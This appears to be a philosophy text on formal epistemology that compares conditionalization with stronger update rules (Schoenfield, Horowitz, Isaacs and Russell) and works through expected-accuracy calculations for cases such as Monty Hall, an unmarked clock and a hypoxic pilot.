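A forecaster can allow for the effect of her forecast by asking how likely a bank run would be once she had published it. Someone updating her credences could do something similar. Instead of asking how likely H is given the evidence E, she could ask how likely H is given that she learns E and responds to it in a certain way. Horowitz sets out a series of rules in which a person conditions on more and more:

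| Rule | New credence p in H |
|---|---|
| Conditionalization | p = c(H given E) |
| Conditionalization* | p = c(H given that she learns E) |
| Conditionalization** | p = c(H given that she learns E and adopts p) |
| Conditionalization*** | p = c(H given that she learns E and adopts p, and p is rational) |

Each added clause describes something that will be true if she plans to respond rationally to E by adopting p and then does so. The additions often make no difference. For example, all four rules give the same result for a friend who hears that the new pet is a salamander, as long as the parent would have announced any other animal just as readily and doesn't care what the friend thinks.

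### Learning that something is true

The first two rules give different results in the Monty Hall problem. A prize is behind one of three doors, and a goat is behind each of the others. You choose door 1. The host, who knows where the prize is, then opens a different door to show you a goat. If the prize is behind door 1, he tosses a coin to choose between doors 2 and 3. Suppose he opens door 3, and let E be the proposition that there is a goat behind it.

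| Prize is behind | Host opens | Prior credence | Is E true? | Do you learn E? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | Door 2 | 1/6 | yes | no |
| Door 1 | Door 3 | 1/6 | yes | yes |
| Door 2 | Door 3 | 1/3 | yes | yes |
| Door 3 | Door 2 | 1/3 | no | no |

E is true in three of these states, which have a total credence of 2/3. Your door wins in two of the three, which have a total credence of 1/3. So

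c(door 1 wins | E) = (1/3) / (2/3) = 1/2

You learn E in only two states, which have a total credence of 1/2, and your door wins in one of them:

c(door 1 wins | you learn E) = (1/6) / (1/2) = 1/3

The host was certain to open door 3 if the prize was behind door 2, but had only an even chance of opening it if the prize was behind door 1. Learning that the host opened door 3 therefore favours door 2 over door 1, but learning only that door 3 has a goat behind it would not. In a long run of games, your door, door 1, wins in a third of those where the host opens door 3. In those games, a credence of 1/3 that your door wins has an expected Brier penalty of 0.22, compared with 0.25 for a credence of 1/2.

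The right answer depends on the host's habits. If he opens door 3 with probability q when the prize is behind door 1, Conditionalization* gives a credence of q/(1 + q) that the prize is behind your door. This is 0 if he avoids door 3 whenever he can. It is 1/2 if he opens door 3 whenever he can, because you then learn E in every state where it is true. Conditioning on E gives 1/2 for every q.

Defenders of ordinary conditionalization can reply that you learn not just E but also that the host opened door 3, and conditioning on that gives 1/3. Described this way, the case shows only that you should condition on everything you learn. Keith Hutchison, who discussed puzzles of this kind in 1999, suggested instead that you should condition on having learned E. Schoenfield takes the name "Conditionalization*" from Hutchison, but defends the rule with an argument that doesn't depend on these puzzles.

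We can't always remove the difference by finding a richer proposition. In Schoenfield's example, you are about to turn on the radio and might learn that it is raining in Singapore. It could be raining there without your learning it. Perhaps you would really learn that the radio is reporting rain, but it could be doing that while you hear only static. Or perhaps you would learn only that you are having the experience of hearing such a report. But you could also miss features of your experience that you might have learned about, such as the reporter's British accent or a slight pause before "Singapore". To make E and learning E equivalent in every case, we would have to say that people learn only about their own experiences and never miss any feature of them that they might have learned about. Schoenfield thinks this view is coherent but very demanding.

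The two can also differ if a person's evidence can include falsehoods, as some philosophers think. Suppose you think that 2 per cent of what you learn from the radio is false, and you learn from it that it is raining in Singapore. Conditionalization would make you certain that it is raining there. Conditionalization* would make you certain that you had learned that it is raining there, but only 0.98 sure that it is.

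### Schoenfield's theorem

Greaves and Wallace's proof that conditionalization has the lowest expected penalty divides the possible states into cells, one for each proposition the person might learn. Schoenfield points out that this requires the propositions to form a partition, so that exactly one of them is true, and the person to be certain that whatever she learns is true. Schoenfield shows that both conditions hold exactly when she is certain, of each proposition she might learn, that it is true if and only if she learns it.

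The Monty Hall case fails this test if you learn only where a goat is. "There is a goat behind door 2" and "there is a goat behind door 3" are both true when the prize is behind your door, door 1. Using these two propositions as cells would double-count the states in which your door wins, so the weights would add up to 4/3 and the sum would no longer be an average of the penalties you might get.

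Schoenfield's repair is to use the cells "she learns E₁", "she learns E₂" and so on. Here "learns E" means that E is the strongest proposition she learns, and learning nothing counts as learning a logical truth, so exactly one cell is always true. The expected penalty of an update rule R is then

the sum, over all states s, of c(s) × (penalty at s of the credences R assigns to what she learns in s)

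The rest of the proof is the same as before, except that the best credences for each cell are now the old ones conditional on having learned E, c(· | she learns E). Conditionalization* therefore has a lower expected penalty than every other update rule, except those that differ from it only in cells with credence 0. Ordinary conditionalization has an equally low expected penalty only when the two rules agree.

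The theorem assumes that a single proposition can capture whatever the person learns, that a rule assigns one probability function to each such proposition, and that the accuracy measure is strictly proper. It also assumes that the weight c(s) is the same whichever rule she follows. Schoenfield's result applies to evidence in general, but it does not cover cases in which beliefs affect their own truth.

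The problem that Handstand raised for Greaves and Wallace's theorem therefore remains. In Pet 3, the parent picks whichever salamander the friend believes she will pick, so a friend who became certain of red would be right. But if the friend's credence in red, given learning "salamander", is 0.5, the formula gives certainty of red an expected penalty of 0.5 instead of zero. Replacing E with learning E doesn't help, because the outcome depends on what the friend does after learning it.

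### The price of conditioning on learning

Conditionalization* has a person condition on having learned E, so it makes her certain that she learned E. Schoenfield compares this to the principle that anyone who knows something is in a position to know that she knows it, which many philosophers reject. The requirement to be certain of what one has learned is weaker in one respect, because it doesn't generate an endless series of further things to know. But it is an instance of a more general requirement. To maximize expected accuracy, a person must be certain of whatever facts determine which credences are rational for her, whenever those facts obtain.

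Conforming to Conditionalization* can be difficult. Carr's paper on doubting one's own rationality adapts an example of Timothy Williamson's in which a woman glances at a clock face with no markings. The minute hand moves in one-minute steps, so the clock has 720 possible readings, and she can't see exactly which one it shows. If the clock shows 4:21, she learns only that it shows 4:20, 4:21 or 4:22. Conditionalization gives her a credence of 1/3 in each. But 4:21 is the only reading at which she would learn exactly that, so Conditionalization* makes her certain that the clock shows 4:21. Her total Brier penalty over the three readings would fall from 2/3 to zero, even though she can't see the difference between 4:21 and 4:20.

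Aaron Bronfman responded to a similar rule by comparing only rules that a person can competently carry out. Schoenfield replies that what is rational for a person would then depend on that person's abilities, or on beliefs about them. A parent might reasonably but wrongly expect that she can't help being certain that her child is the best player on the team. If she may choose only among rules she believes she can follow, she is required to be certain that the child is the best player, even if she later sees clearly that the child is mediocre.

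Schoenfield also argues that the theory is about ideal processing of information, and that Conditionalization* is just a way of processing what one has learned, in which one takes E, forms the proposition that one learned E, and conditions on that. This is convincing about Monty Hall, since a contestant can easily think about what the host did, but less so about the clock, because the woman can't tell which of several similar propositions she has learned. A defender could answer that ordinary conditionalization already requires her credences to shift with every movement of the hand, so it too relies on differences she can't detect.

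Carr traces the trouble to a mixture of two approaches. Greaves and Wallace score a credence function even in states where the person doesn't have it, but they score a response to E only in states where E is her evidence. So their calculation uses facts about her evidence and leaves out facts about her credences. Carr's alternative leaves out both. It scores responses at pairs of a state and a body of evidence, even when she wouldn't have that evidence in that state.

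If the woman spreads her prior credence evenly over the pairs, she gives each of the three clock readings a credence of 1/3. The approach also gives the right answer in Monty Hall. Your prior credence that the prize is behind door 1 is 1/3, split equally between the two goats you might learn about. When you learn about the goat behind door 3, you compare 1/6 for door 1 with 1/3 for door 2, so your credence in door 1 is 1/3. These results are a considerable attraction, but both depend on how the prior is divided among the pairs. Carr admits that the approach so far places few limits on how people should respond to evidence, and that it still needs an account of what it means to have a credence in such a pair.

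We could also remove the mixture by including more in the calculation. If it should include the fact that she learns E, perhaps it should also include the fact that she adopts a certain credence in response.

### Conditioning on one's own response

That is what Conditionalization** does:

p = c(H | she learns E and adopts p)

Here p appears on both sides of the equation, so she has to try a value of p and check whether the rule returns the same value. Under the two weaker rules, she can look up one conditional credence and adopt it.

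For a person who knows the response function f, the right-hand side is f(p), so the rule requires that p = f(p). Conditionalization** therefore permits only the fixed points of f. In Pet 3, for example, it permits a credence of 0.5 in red but not 0.7.

The permitted credences often differ from the ones that minimize the expected penalty:

| Case | Permitted by Conditionalization** | Lowest act-sensitive Brier penalty |
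|---|---|---|
| Pet 3 | 0, 0.5 and 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Leap | every credence | 0 or 1 |
| Promotion | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Strong help (b = 0.8) | 0.5 | 0 or 1 |
| Frustrating Handstand | none | 0.5 |

Horowitz uses Pet 3 to argue that Conditionalization** leads away from conditionalization. Horowitz concludes that being certain of red after learning "salamander" is a better plan than having a credence of 0.5 in red, because certainty guarantees perfect accuracy. But both credences satisfy the equation, so the equation gives no reason to prefer certainty. The preference comes from Horowitz's separate assumption that a plan for belief has good results insofar as it leads to accurate beliefs. On that assumption, certainty is better because its inaccuracy is 0, compared with 0.25 for the credence of 0.5.

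Once we have the assumption about accuracy, we no longer need the equation to choose between the two plans. The assumption and the equation can also conflict. When confidence strongly helps a jumper, she minimizes her expected penalty by being certain of success, although her chance would then be only 0.9. This credence does not satisfy the equation. One could combine them by choosing the most accurate credence among those that satisfy the equation. This would recommend 0 or 1 in Pet 3 and Leap, and 0.5 when confidence strongly helps. It would still recommend nothing in Frustrating Handstand.

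The credences that satisfy the equation are the ones a person can keep after noticing that she has them. This is a good reason to want the equation satisfied, though it is unrelated to accuracy, and it was Reaber's reason for favouring fixed points.

It doesn't matter for this purpose whether her credence affects H or is merely a sign of it. In Arrogance, if the man starts with a credence of 0.3 and learns nothing from outside, he stays at 0.3 under Conditionalization*. Only 0.5 satisfies the equation for Conditionalization**, even though his beliefs won't change his character.

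We can also reach Conditionalization** from Schoenfield's work, which shows that the theorem holds for any way of dividing up the possibilities. The best credences for a person to adopt whenever a given cell is true are her old credences conditional on that cell. The cells can specify her response as well as her evidence, as in "she learns 'salamander' and adopts a credence of 0.7 in red". The best credence in red for this cell is 0.5 or 1, but anyone who adopts it is no longer in the cell. She can follow the theorem's advice only if the best credence for a cell is the one she adopts in that cell. This is why Conditionalization** can give several answers or none, whereas the theorem always gives exactly one for the weaker rule.

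### What the prior already takes into account

It may seem that Conditionalization* ignores the effects of belief altogether. It doesn't, because the prior credences reflect what the person expects to believe. By the ordinary rules of probability,

c(H | she learns E) = the sum, over all credences q, of c(she adopts q | she learns E) × c(H | she learns E and adopts q)

If she knows the response function, the last term is f(q). Her credence in H given that she learns E is therefore an average of the chances her possible responses would produce, weighted by how likely she thinks each response is.

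Suppose the friend in Pet 3 is inclined to expect red things. On learning "salamander", the friend thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of becoming certain of red, a 10 per cent chance of becoming certain of spotted, and a 30 per cent chance of staying neutral at 0.5. The friend's credence in red, given learning "salamander", should then be

0.6 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.75

This is a sensible prediction for the friend to make beforehand. But Conditionalization* also tells the friend to adopt 0.75 afterwards, and once the friend does, the chance of red will be either 0.5 or 1. The prediction was an average over responses of 0, 0.5 and 1, and gave no weight to a response of 0.75.

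In Marxen's Painful Prep, Sony's credence of 0.5 that his course will go badly is also an average over his possible future beliefs. But if he still has that credence when it is time to prepare, he isn't pessimistic enough to be deterred from preparing, and the course will probably go well. Such an average is a good guide only until one of those beliefs starts to affect the outcome.

A person's prediction and her response can't come apart in this way if she is certain that she will follow Conditionalization*. Let r be her credence in H given that she learns E, and suppose she knows what r is. If she is sure that she will respond to E by adopting r, all the weight in the average falls on r:

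r = c(H | she learns E)
= c(H | she learns E and adopts r)

So r satisfies the equation for Conditionalization**. Anyone who is sure she will follow the weaker rule can therefore expect to satisfy the stronger one too.

This restricts the priors that such a person can have. For the jumper whom confidence helps only somewhat, f(x) = 0.3 + 0.4x. If she thinks she has a 75 per cent chance of ending up with a credence of 0.9 and a 25 per cent chance of ending up with 0.1, her prior credence in success should be 0.58. If she adopted that credence, her chance of success would be about 0.53. But if she is sure that she will conditionalize, her prior r must equal 0.3 + 0.4r, so it must be 0.5. Her prior must also be 0.5 in Promotion, and 0, 0.5 or 1 in Pet 3, but it can be anything in Leap.

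In Frustrating Handstand, you succeed if and only if your credence is at most 0.5. If you know how the case works and what r is, no value of r lets you be coherently certain that you will conditionalize. You could think your credence is equally likely to end up on either side of the threshold, which would make r equal to 0.5. But if you then conditionalized, you would be guaranteed to succeed, and you could work this out as soon as you noticed that you had conditionalized.

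Pet 3 is therefore a weaker objection to conditionalization than it first appears. If the friend is sure of conditionalizing and has a prior of 0.5, the equation for Conditionalization** is satisfied, so any objection has to come from comparing how accurate different responses would be. Conditional credences alone can't supply this comparison, because the friend gives zero credence to becoming certain of red, and the formula for the probability of red given that response divides by zero. To see that certainty would be more accurate, the friend has to consider what the parent *would* do in response to it. The argument then relies on the causal formula for expected accuracy, not just on conditioning on a stronger proposition.

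### Conditioning on the response being rational

Conditionalization*** adds that the response is rational:

p = c(H | she learns E and adopts p, and p is the rational response)

Horowitz adds this clause because someone who plans to respond rationally, and succeeds, will have responded rationally. The clause changes nothing in Pet 3, because if the friend is certain of red, the parent will choose red whether or not that certainty is rational. It makes a difference when a person might have misjudged what her evidence supports.

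Suppose a trainee doctor looks at a scan and adopts a credence of 0.9 that the patient's wrist is broken. The hospital's records show that trainees who reach 0.9 on scans this difficult have assessed them correctly only half the time. When they have, the wrist is broken in 90 per cent of cases, and when they haven't, it is broken in 50 per cent. The trainee can't tell just by looking at the scan whether she has assessed it correctly. Given that she sees the scan and adopts 0.9, the probability of a break is

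0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7

So a credence of 0.9 fails the Conditionalization** test. But the probability of a break given that 0.9 is also the rational response to the scan is 0.9, so that credence passes the Conditionalization*** test.

To see why this happens in general, let t be the probability that p is rational, given that she learns E and adopts p. Then

c(H | she learns E and adopts p) = t × c(H | the same, and p is rational) + (1 − t) × c(H | the same, and p is not rational)

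The hospital's records matter to the trainee because they lower t. Conditioning on the claim that her response is rational amounts to setting t to 1, whatever the records show. Even if they showed that trainees were right only one time in ten, a credence of 0.9 would still pass. This is why Horowitz thinks the rule would always have people ignore evidence that they have responded irrationally.

The rule also gives the trainee little help in choosing a credence. Suppose the rational response to the scan might instead be 0.6. Conditional on its being 0.6, the probability of a break is 0.6, so 0.6 passes the test too. The same holds for every credence that might be rational, provided she would defer to the rational credence if she learned what it was. So she can use the rule to choose among them only if she already knows which is rational, which is what she wanted to learn from an update rule.

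Someone who did know this would not need the hospital's records. Schoenfield (2015), in *Bridging Rationality and Accuracy*, imagines such a person, Pria, who is perfectly rational but has no evidence yet. Pria programs a robot with a set of credences for each body of evidence it might receive, and wants those credences to be as accurate as possible. If Pria is certain which response to each body of evidence is rational, she can make the robot more accurate by making it certain too.

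Suppose the robot receives weather data that support rain and a report that its reasoning is faulty. A fault in the robot doesn't make rain less likely, so Pria will program it to expect rain regardless of the report. This is good programming, because the robot will have whatever credences Pria chooses for it. But nobody has fixed the trainee's credences in this way, and the records are her best evidence that she may have misread the scan.

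## Judging a plan by what holds if it is carried out

Unlike Pria's robot, the trainee can only decide how to respond to the scan and then try to respond that way. A decision about how to respond to evidence is a kind of plan, and philosophers often describe conditionalization as one. In a paper presented to the Aristotelian Society in October 2025, Horowitz treats it as a plan and argues that it is a bad one.

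### Horowitz's argument

The argument has three premises:

1. First-person: the most natural way to evaluate a plan is to look ahead from the point of view of the person making it.
2. Execution: a plan is good insofar as it yields good results when she carries it out.
3. Accuracy First: a plan for what to believe yields good results insofar as it leads to accurate beliefs.

Horowitz defends First-person by pointing out that a plan is meant to guide the planner's own choices, so a good plan should look good to her. "Good results" therefore means the results the planner can expect, and a plan isn't bad just because misleading evidence turns up.

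Execution explains how we can compare plans that nobody will ever carry out. Horowitz doesn't expect to win the London Marathon. But planning to give half the prize money to charity and save the rest for her children's education is better than planning to throw it all down a sewer, because of what would happen if she won and carried out each plan.

Suppose the friend in Pet 3 plans to become certain of red on hearing "salamander". The friend carries out this plan only in situations where they both hear the news and become certain of red, so by Execution only those situations matter. The pet is sure to be red in those situations, so this plan is better than planning to have a credence of 0.5, even if conditionalization requires 0.5. Horowitz gets from planning to the starred rules, which have people condition on more than they have learned, by considering only the situations where a plan is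 carried out.

Horowitz concludes from this that the premises conflict with conditionalization and also seem to give the wrong answer, since a credence of 0.5 looks rational in Pet 3 and certainty doesn't. Horowitz keeps conditionalization but gives up the idea that we can support it by showing that it is a good plan.

### Looking ahead

Horowitz partly blames First-person. When someone evaluates a plan in advance, she can use everything she expects to be true when she carries it out. But when the time comes, she may not realize she is in the situation she planned for, so she may not know everything she relied on when she evaluated the plan.

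This is a good explanation of what goes wrong with the unmarked clock. The woman can work out beforehand that certainty about 4:21 would be perfectly accurate whenever the clock shows that time, but when she looks at the clock, she can't tell that it shows 4:21. The explanation doesn't work for Pet 3, because the friend knows, both before and after hearing the news, how the parent chooses. Even a friend who had made no plans would see, on hearing "salamander", that certainty of red would be accurate. The trouble must come from one of the other premises.

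### Whether carrying out a plan counts as information

To evaluate a plan to have a credence of 0.7, we obviously have to score that credence. It is less obvious that we should also change the probabilities of the events it is about. Execution requires this change, while the act-insensitive formula leaves the probabilities as they were.

For ordinary plans, such as turning on the oven to cook dinner, Execution is clearly right. So a critic of Execution has to say that plans for belief are different. Konek and Levinstein's distinction between acts and states provides a reason to treat them differently. On their view, Execution is a fine way to judge the act of adopting a credence, but not whether the credence itself is rational.

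"If the plan is carried out" is also ambiguous, because we can consider only what carrying out the plan would cause, or also what it would be evidence for. Horowitz asks how likely the pet is to be red *given that* the friend comes to believe it is, which treats the belief as evidence. In Pet 3 the choice doesn't matter, because the belief also causes the parent to pick red. In Arrogance it does matter, because the man's credence is evidence about his character but doesn't affect it. If he starts at 0.3, a plan to stay there looks best when we count only effects, but a plan to have a credence of 0.5 looks better when we treat his credence as evidence.

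The word "yields" suggests that only a plan's effects count, since a plan doesn't yield what it merely indicates. But Conditionalization** also counts what carrying out the plan would indicate. We therefore can't get from Execution to Conditionalization** unless we also accept that a plan can be better or worse because of what carrying it out would reveal.

### Whether accuracy is the right result to want

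Horowitz suggests two arguments for Accuracy First. One is that truth is what matters most in belief, so a good plan for belief should promote it. The other, which Horowitz admits is rough, starts from immodesty, the idea that a rational person regards her own credences as the most accurate available. If such a person judges her present credences by accuracy, it would be odd for her to judge her plans by something else.

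The argument from immodesty doesn't support Horowitz's verdict on Pet 3. A friend with a credence of 0.5 in red can be immodest, because her own credence looks best by the act-insensitive formula. To conclude that certainty is the better plan, we also have to count its effect on the parent, which immodesty doesn't require.

The verdict would change if we scored plans by how closely the credence matches the chance it produces. Horowitz grants that there is something fitting about having a credence of 0.5 in a proposition with a probability of 0.5. On this measure, the three fixed points in Pet 3 would tie, so the friend would have no reason to give up a credence of 0.5, but also no reason to prefer it to certainty. Adopting the measure would therefore not be enough to show that certainty is irrational here.

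Accuracy First and conditionalization can also conflict without self-fulfilling beliefs. Externalists about evidence, as *Updating for Externalists* (Gallow 2018) uses the term, think that your evidence doesn't always entail what your evidence is. Schultheis argues that externalists must choose between conditionalization and the claim that the rational update rule maximizes expected accuracy, even though the usual argument for this relies on assumptions externalists reject.

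### Whether Pet 3 refutes Execution

Not everyone shares the intuition that certainty is irrational in Pet 3. The case of the friendly demon's coin is nearly the same, and Willard-Kyle permits either belief there. If that is right, Execution isn't wrong to allow certainty. But Execution also implies that adopting a credence of 0.5 is a worse plan, and we can accept that certainty is permissible without thinking that being unsure is a mistake.

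Under Execution, the friend also has two equally good plans, one to be certain that the pet is red and one to be certain that it is spotted. Ties between ordinary plans are harmless, since someone who likes two hotels equally can book either. But it seems arbitrary to be certain that the pet is red when one could just as well have been certain that it is spotted. This supports Horowitz's view that responding to evidence is not much like carrying out the best available plan.

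Greaves's Imps case is a stronger objection to combining Execution with Accuracy First. If we score one proposition for each child, Emily's best plan is to deny that there is a child in front of her, which nearly everyone agrees would be irrational. So either we have scored the wrong propositions, as Joyce and Weatherson argue, or the best plan by these standards can include an irrational belief.

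Execution could still be true of plans in that case. It would be odd, but not contradictory, to say that Emily has an excellent plan for becoming accurate but would be irrational to believe what it requires. Pet 3 alone doesn't force us to say this, because we could instead conclude that certainty of red is rational and conditionalization is wrong.

### Making a plan and following it

Another option is to replace Execution. People often fail to carry out their plans, and sensible planners allow for this. *Bridging Rationality and Accuracy* gives the example of someone who always runs half an hour late and wants to leave the house at 10:30. She does best to plan to leave at 10:00, even though a plan to leave at 10:30 would be the best one to follow.

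Similarly, a trip to the moon might be a better holiday than a trip to Paris, but someone who planned one would probably spend the week trying to arrange it or unhappy at home. But a plan that will probably fail can still be worth making. For example, someone who plans to give up smoking may smoke less even if she doesn't stop.

Horowitz uses the name Attempt for the corresponding principle that a plan is good insofar as trying to carry it out yields good results. Schoenfield had proposed it, in different words, to explain what people should believe when they have reason to doubt their own reasoning.

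*An Accuracy Based Approach to Higher Order Evidence* (Schoenfield 2018) gives the example of Aisha, a pilot working out whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She concludes that she does, and her instruments and maps support this to degree 0.99. She then realizes that she is flying so high that she is at risk of hypoxia, which impairs reasoning. Pilots who do such calculations at that altitude reach the right conclusion only half the time.

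Conditionalization tells her to keep her credence at 0.99. The state of her brain doesn't affect how much fuel is in the tank, so the day before the flight she would have thought that much fuel was equally likely, given those readings, whether or not she was going to be impaired. Horowitz notes that the starred rules presumably give the same answer. Many philosophers think this answer is wrong and that she should drop to 0.5.

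David Christensen suggested that conditionalization might give the lower credence if we describe Aisha's evidence as "I am impaired now" instead of "Aisha is impaired on Monday". Schoenfield replies that this doesn't help if the aim is to maximize expected accuracy, because someone choosing a rule on Sunday should condition on the fact that Aisha *will learn* on Monday that she is impaired. If she learns only truths, that amounts to conditioning on her being impaired on Monday, which again leaves her credence at 0.99.

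The lower credence looks better if we consider what will happen when she tries to follow each policy:

| Policy | Expected penalty if she carries it out | Expected penalty if she tries to |
|---|---|---|
| Have the credence the readings support | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| Have a credence of 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If Aisha tries to have the credence that the readings support, she will be 0.99 sure of whatever conclusion she reaches. Half the time she will be right, with a penalty of 0.01², and half the time wrong, with a penalty of 0.99², so her average penalty is 0.49. A credence of 0.5 requires no calculation, so even an impaired pilot can adopt it.

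The general form of this policy, which Horowitz calls Always Suspend, is to suspend judgment about any calculations you do in the air whenever you learn that you are too high. It relies on the fact that hypoxia tends to cause subtle mistakes rather than obvious ones. A pilot is more likely to misjudge what her fuel readings add up to than to miss that she is flying too high.

This is why Horowitz thinks that Attempt leads even further from conditionalization than Execution. Execution has a person condition on something stronger than what she learned, but in Hypoxia it still recommends the same credence as conditionalization. Attempt recommends a different credence because it has her give up a conclusion that her evidence supports. Schoenfield adds that Attempt may conflict with probabilistic coherence, since a person who doubts her own reasoning might have to be unsure of a logical truth.

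### Objections to Attempt

Schoenfield rejects a simpler defence of the lower credence, which is that nobody can be required to do what she can't do. Even if Aisha isn't hypoxic and can assess the readings, it still seems that she should be less confident. And a sports fan whose hopes and fears distort her predictions is irrational when she follows them, even if she knows that she can't help it.

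Attempt has odd consequences too. Schoenfield points out that if Aisha could choose to be guided by whatever credence the readings support, without working it out, she should prefer that to a credence of 0.5. She would then turn back only if the readings showed she was short of fuel. So someone can have the credence that Attempt recommends and still prefer the one that part of her evidence supports.

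Attempt is also vulnerable to bribes. Suppose your evidence plainly entails a proposition, and you know that God will make all your other beliefs true if you deny it. The best plan to make seems to be a plan to deny it. Schoenfield leaves this problem open and notes that it affects the accuracy-based approach in general. So rejecting Execution in favour of Attempt doesn't avoid the difficulty in Imps.

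Schoenfield also suggests that "rational" may be ambiguous. When deciding how to form our beliefs, we may want the plan that is best to make, but for other purposes we may want the plan that is best to follow. That would explain why both answers about Aisha have some appeal.

In *Best Laid Plans*, Topey argues that the two standards never recommend different rules if we assume the same abilities in applying each. Greaves and Wallace compare only available rules. Topey counts a rule as available if the person can reasonably be sure of following it if she tries. For these rules, trying to follow the rule has the same expected accuracy as following it.

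Suppose she can't be sure of following some rule r. If she tries, her credences will form some pattern, perhaps a partly random one, which we can describe as another rule, s. She can be sure of following s, because she only has to try to follow r. So s was already among the available rules. If following the best available rule is better than following s, then trying to follow that rule is also better than trying to follow r.

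If Aisha is certain that her reasoning is perfect, she should plan for 0.99 by either standard. If she isn't, having the credence that the readings support isn't an option for her, and neither standard recommends it. Topey concludes that Schoenfield's real disagreement with Greaves and Wallace is about how idealized a believer we should consider.

This is a convincing account of that disagreement, but it doesn't make Attempt equivalent to Execution as Horowitz uses it. Horowitz applies Execution even to plans a person can't carry out, such as a plan for what to do with the prize from a marathon she can't win. Topey's argument needs a version of Execution that compares only plans a person can be sure of carrying out.

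### Planning with fallible guesses

In *Updating Without Evidence*, Isaacs and Russell (2022) let a person plan to follow any rule, including the omniscient rule of being certain of all truths. They judge the plan by the accuracy she can expect if she tries to follow it.

In their simplest models, a person guesses which state of the world she is in and adopts the credences she planned for that state. Suppose the person with the barometer plans to follow the omniscient rule. When she sees the barometer falling, she will guess that it is going to rain and become certain that it will. Her plan therefore has a higher expected penalty than a plan to conditionalize, even though no rule is better than the omniscient rule if she actually follows it.

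To find the best plan in general, let P(s, t) be the probability that the actual state is s and she guesses that it is t. She will have the credences she planned for t whenever she guesses t. With a strictly proper measure, the best credence in s to plan for state t is therefore

P(the state is s | she guesses t) = P(s, t) / P(she guesses t)

The proof is Greaves and Wallace's, with guesses in place of evidence.

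### The unmarked clock

Isaacs and Russell's version of the unmarked clock has a single pointer with twelve equally likely positions. A person who looks at it is equally likely to guess the right position, the one before it or the one after it. Under Conditionalization, she should divide her credence equally among the actual position and its two neighbours, while under Conditionalization* she should be certain of the actual position.

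Each combination of a position and a possible guess has a probability of 1/12 × 1/3 = 1/36. She can guess "4" only if the pointer is at 3, 4 or 5, so the total probability of that guess is 3/36. Given that she guesses 4, each of the three positions has a probability of

(1/36) / (3/36) = 1/3

The best plan for a pointer at 4 is thus to have a credence of 1/3 in each of 3, 4 and 5, as conditionalization requires. The Brier penalties, added up over the twelve positions, are:

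| Plan | Penalty if she follows it exactly | Expected penalty if she tries to |
|---|---|---|
| Be certain of the exact position | 0 | 1.33 |
| Conditionalize | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Ignore the clock | 0.92 | 0.92 |

She will usually fail to conditionalize, because two times out of three she will centre her credences on the wrong position. But the right position will still be one of the three she considers possible, so the mistake won't make her worse off.

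We can't avoid the problem of failure by allowing only rules that she is sure to follow. Whatever she plans to do when the pointer is at 4, she might do when it is at 3 or 5. If she had to be sure of following her plan, it would have to prescribe the same credences for neighbouring positions, and therefore for all twelve, so she would have to ignore the clock. Topey can avoid this result by counting random rules as available, including the rule of spreading one's credence around whatever position one happens to guess.

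Attempt doesn't always lead further from conditionalization. In the clock case it favours conditionalization over Conditionalization*, the reverse of what one might expect from Hypoxia. But this result depends on her being equally likely to make each guess. If she guessed correctly half the time and missed by one place in each direction a quarter of the time, the best plan for a pointer at 4 would be a credence of 1/2 in 4 and 1/4 in each neighbour, which she couldn't reach by conditioning her even prior on any set of positions.

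### An old friend

In another of Isaacs and Russell's examples, you are waiting in a café for an old friend. The next person to come in is equally likely to be your friend or a stranger who looks similar. You will always recognize your friend, but if the person is a stranger, you have an even chance of mistaking them for your friend, and you can't detect the mistake by introspection.

| Who comes in | Your guess | Probability |
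|---|---|---|
| Friend | Friend | 1/2 |
| Stranger | Friend | 1/4 |
| Stranger | Stranger | 1/4 |

Let x be the credence in "friend" that you plan to have if your friend comes in. You will end up with it in the first two rows, which contribute

(1/2)(1 − x)² + (1/4)x²

to your expected penalty. The slope of this expression is −(1 − x) + x/2, which is zero at x = 2/3. We can get the same answer directly, by asking how likely it is to be your friend given that you guess it is:

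(1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3

You guess "stranger" only when it really is a stranger, so the credence in "friend" to plan for a stranger is 0.

This is surprising, because it would be natural to say that you have conclusive evidence when you see your friend and no useful evidence when you see a stranger. Conditionalizing on that evidence would mean being certain if it is your friend and staying at 0.5 if it isn't. As a plan, this does badly:

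| Planned credence in "friend" if it is your friend | If it is a stranger | Expected penalty of trying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2/3 | 0 | 0.17 |

Planning to conditionalize is worse than planning to ignore who comes in, because a quarter of the time it will make you certain that a stranger is your friend. Your prior is 0.5 in each of the two states, so conditioning on any set of them could give you only a credence of 0, 0.5 or 1, and the best plan isn't to do that.

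Isaacs and Russell say the guess can just be a device for calculating how your credences are likely to depend on the world. It needn't be a real mental event, and you needn't have any opinion about it, so you needn't be conditionalizing on the proposition that you guessed "friend". Schwarz uses "imaginary" propositions for a similar purpose in a model of an agent with an imperfect temperature sensor. Each state of the sensor makes the agent certain of an imaginary proposition, but not of any hypothesis about the temperature.

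A more serious doubt is whether 2/3 is the rational credence when your friend really is standing there. That credence is a compromise between this situation and one in which you are looking at a stranger, which makes sense if you are choosing one plan for both. But someone who thinks that a familiar face can give you conclusive evidence will say that you should be certain when you see your friend, whatever you would have done in front of a stranger.

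Isaacs and Russell also prove when the best plan is to conditionalize on the true cell of a partition. In their guess models, this happens if and only if your guess is certain to be in the right cell and your chance of making any particular guess in that cell is the same in all of its states. The barometer case meets both conditions, since the person never misreads the barometer and her guess about rain doesn't depend on whether it will rain.

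A person can also miss the credence they aim for in ways that don't resemble guessing. In a third example, your brother has won a music competition, which gives him a 0.9 chance of getting into the school he wants, but you are too invested in his success to sustain a credence of 0.9. If you aim for 0.8 or more, you become certain that he will get in, and if you aim for between 0.2 and 0.8, you end up at 0.5. By the Brier penalty, you should aim high, because the expected penalty is 0.10 for certainty and 0.25 for a credence of 0.5. By the logarithmic penalty, you should aim for the middle, because being certain of a falsehood has an infinite penalty. The theorem about conditionalization recommends the same thing under every strictly proper measure, but what Attempt recommends can depend on the measure.

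### Plans that affect the outcome

Isaacs and Russell's guess models don't allow for self-fulfilling outcomes. The probability P(s, t) is the same whatever the person plans, so her plan affects which credences she ends up with but not which state she is in. Isaacs and Russell state this assumption and attribute it to Greaves and Wallace too. In a footnote, they acknowledge that it can fail for beliefs about one's own beliefs, but they leave such cases aside. For example, it might seem worth giving a little credence to 2 + 2 = 5 to be right that somebody does.

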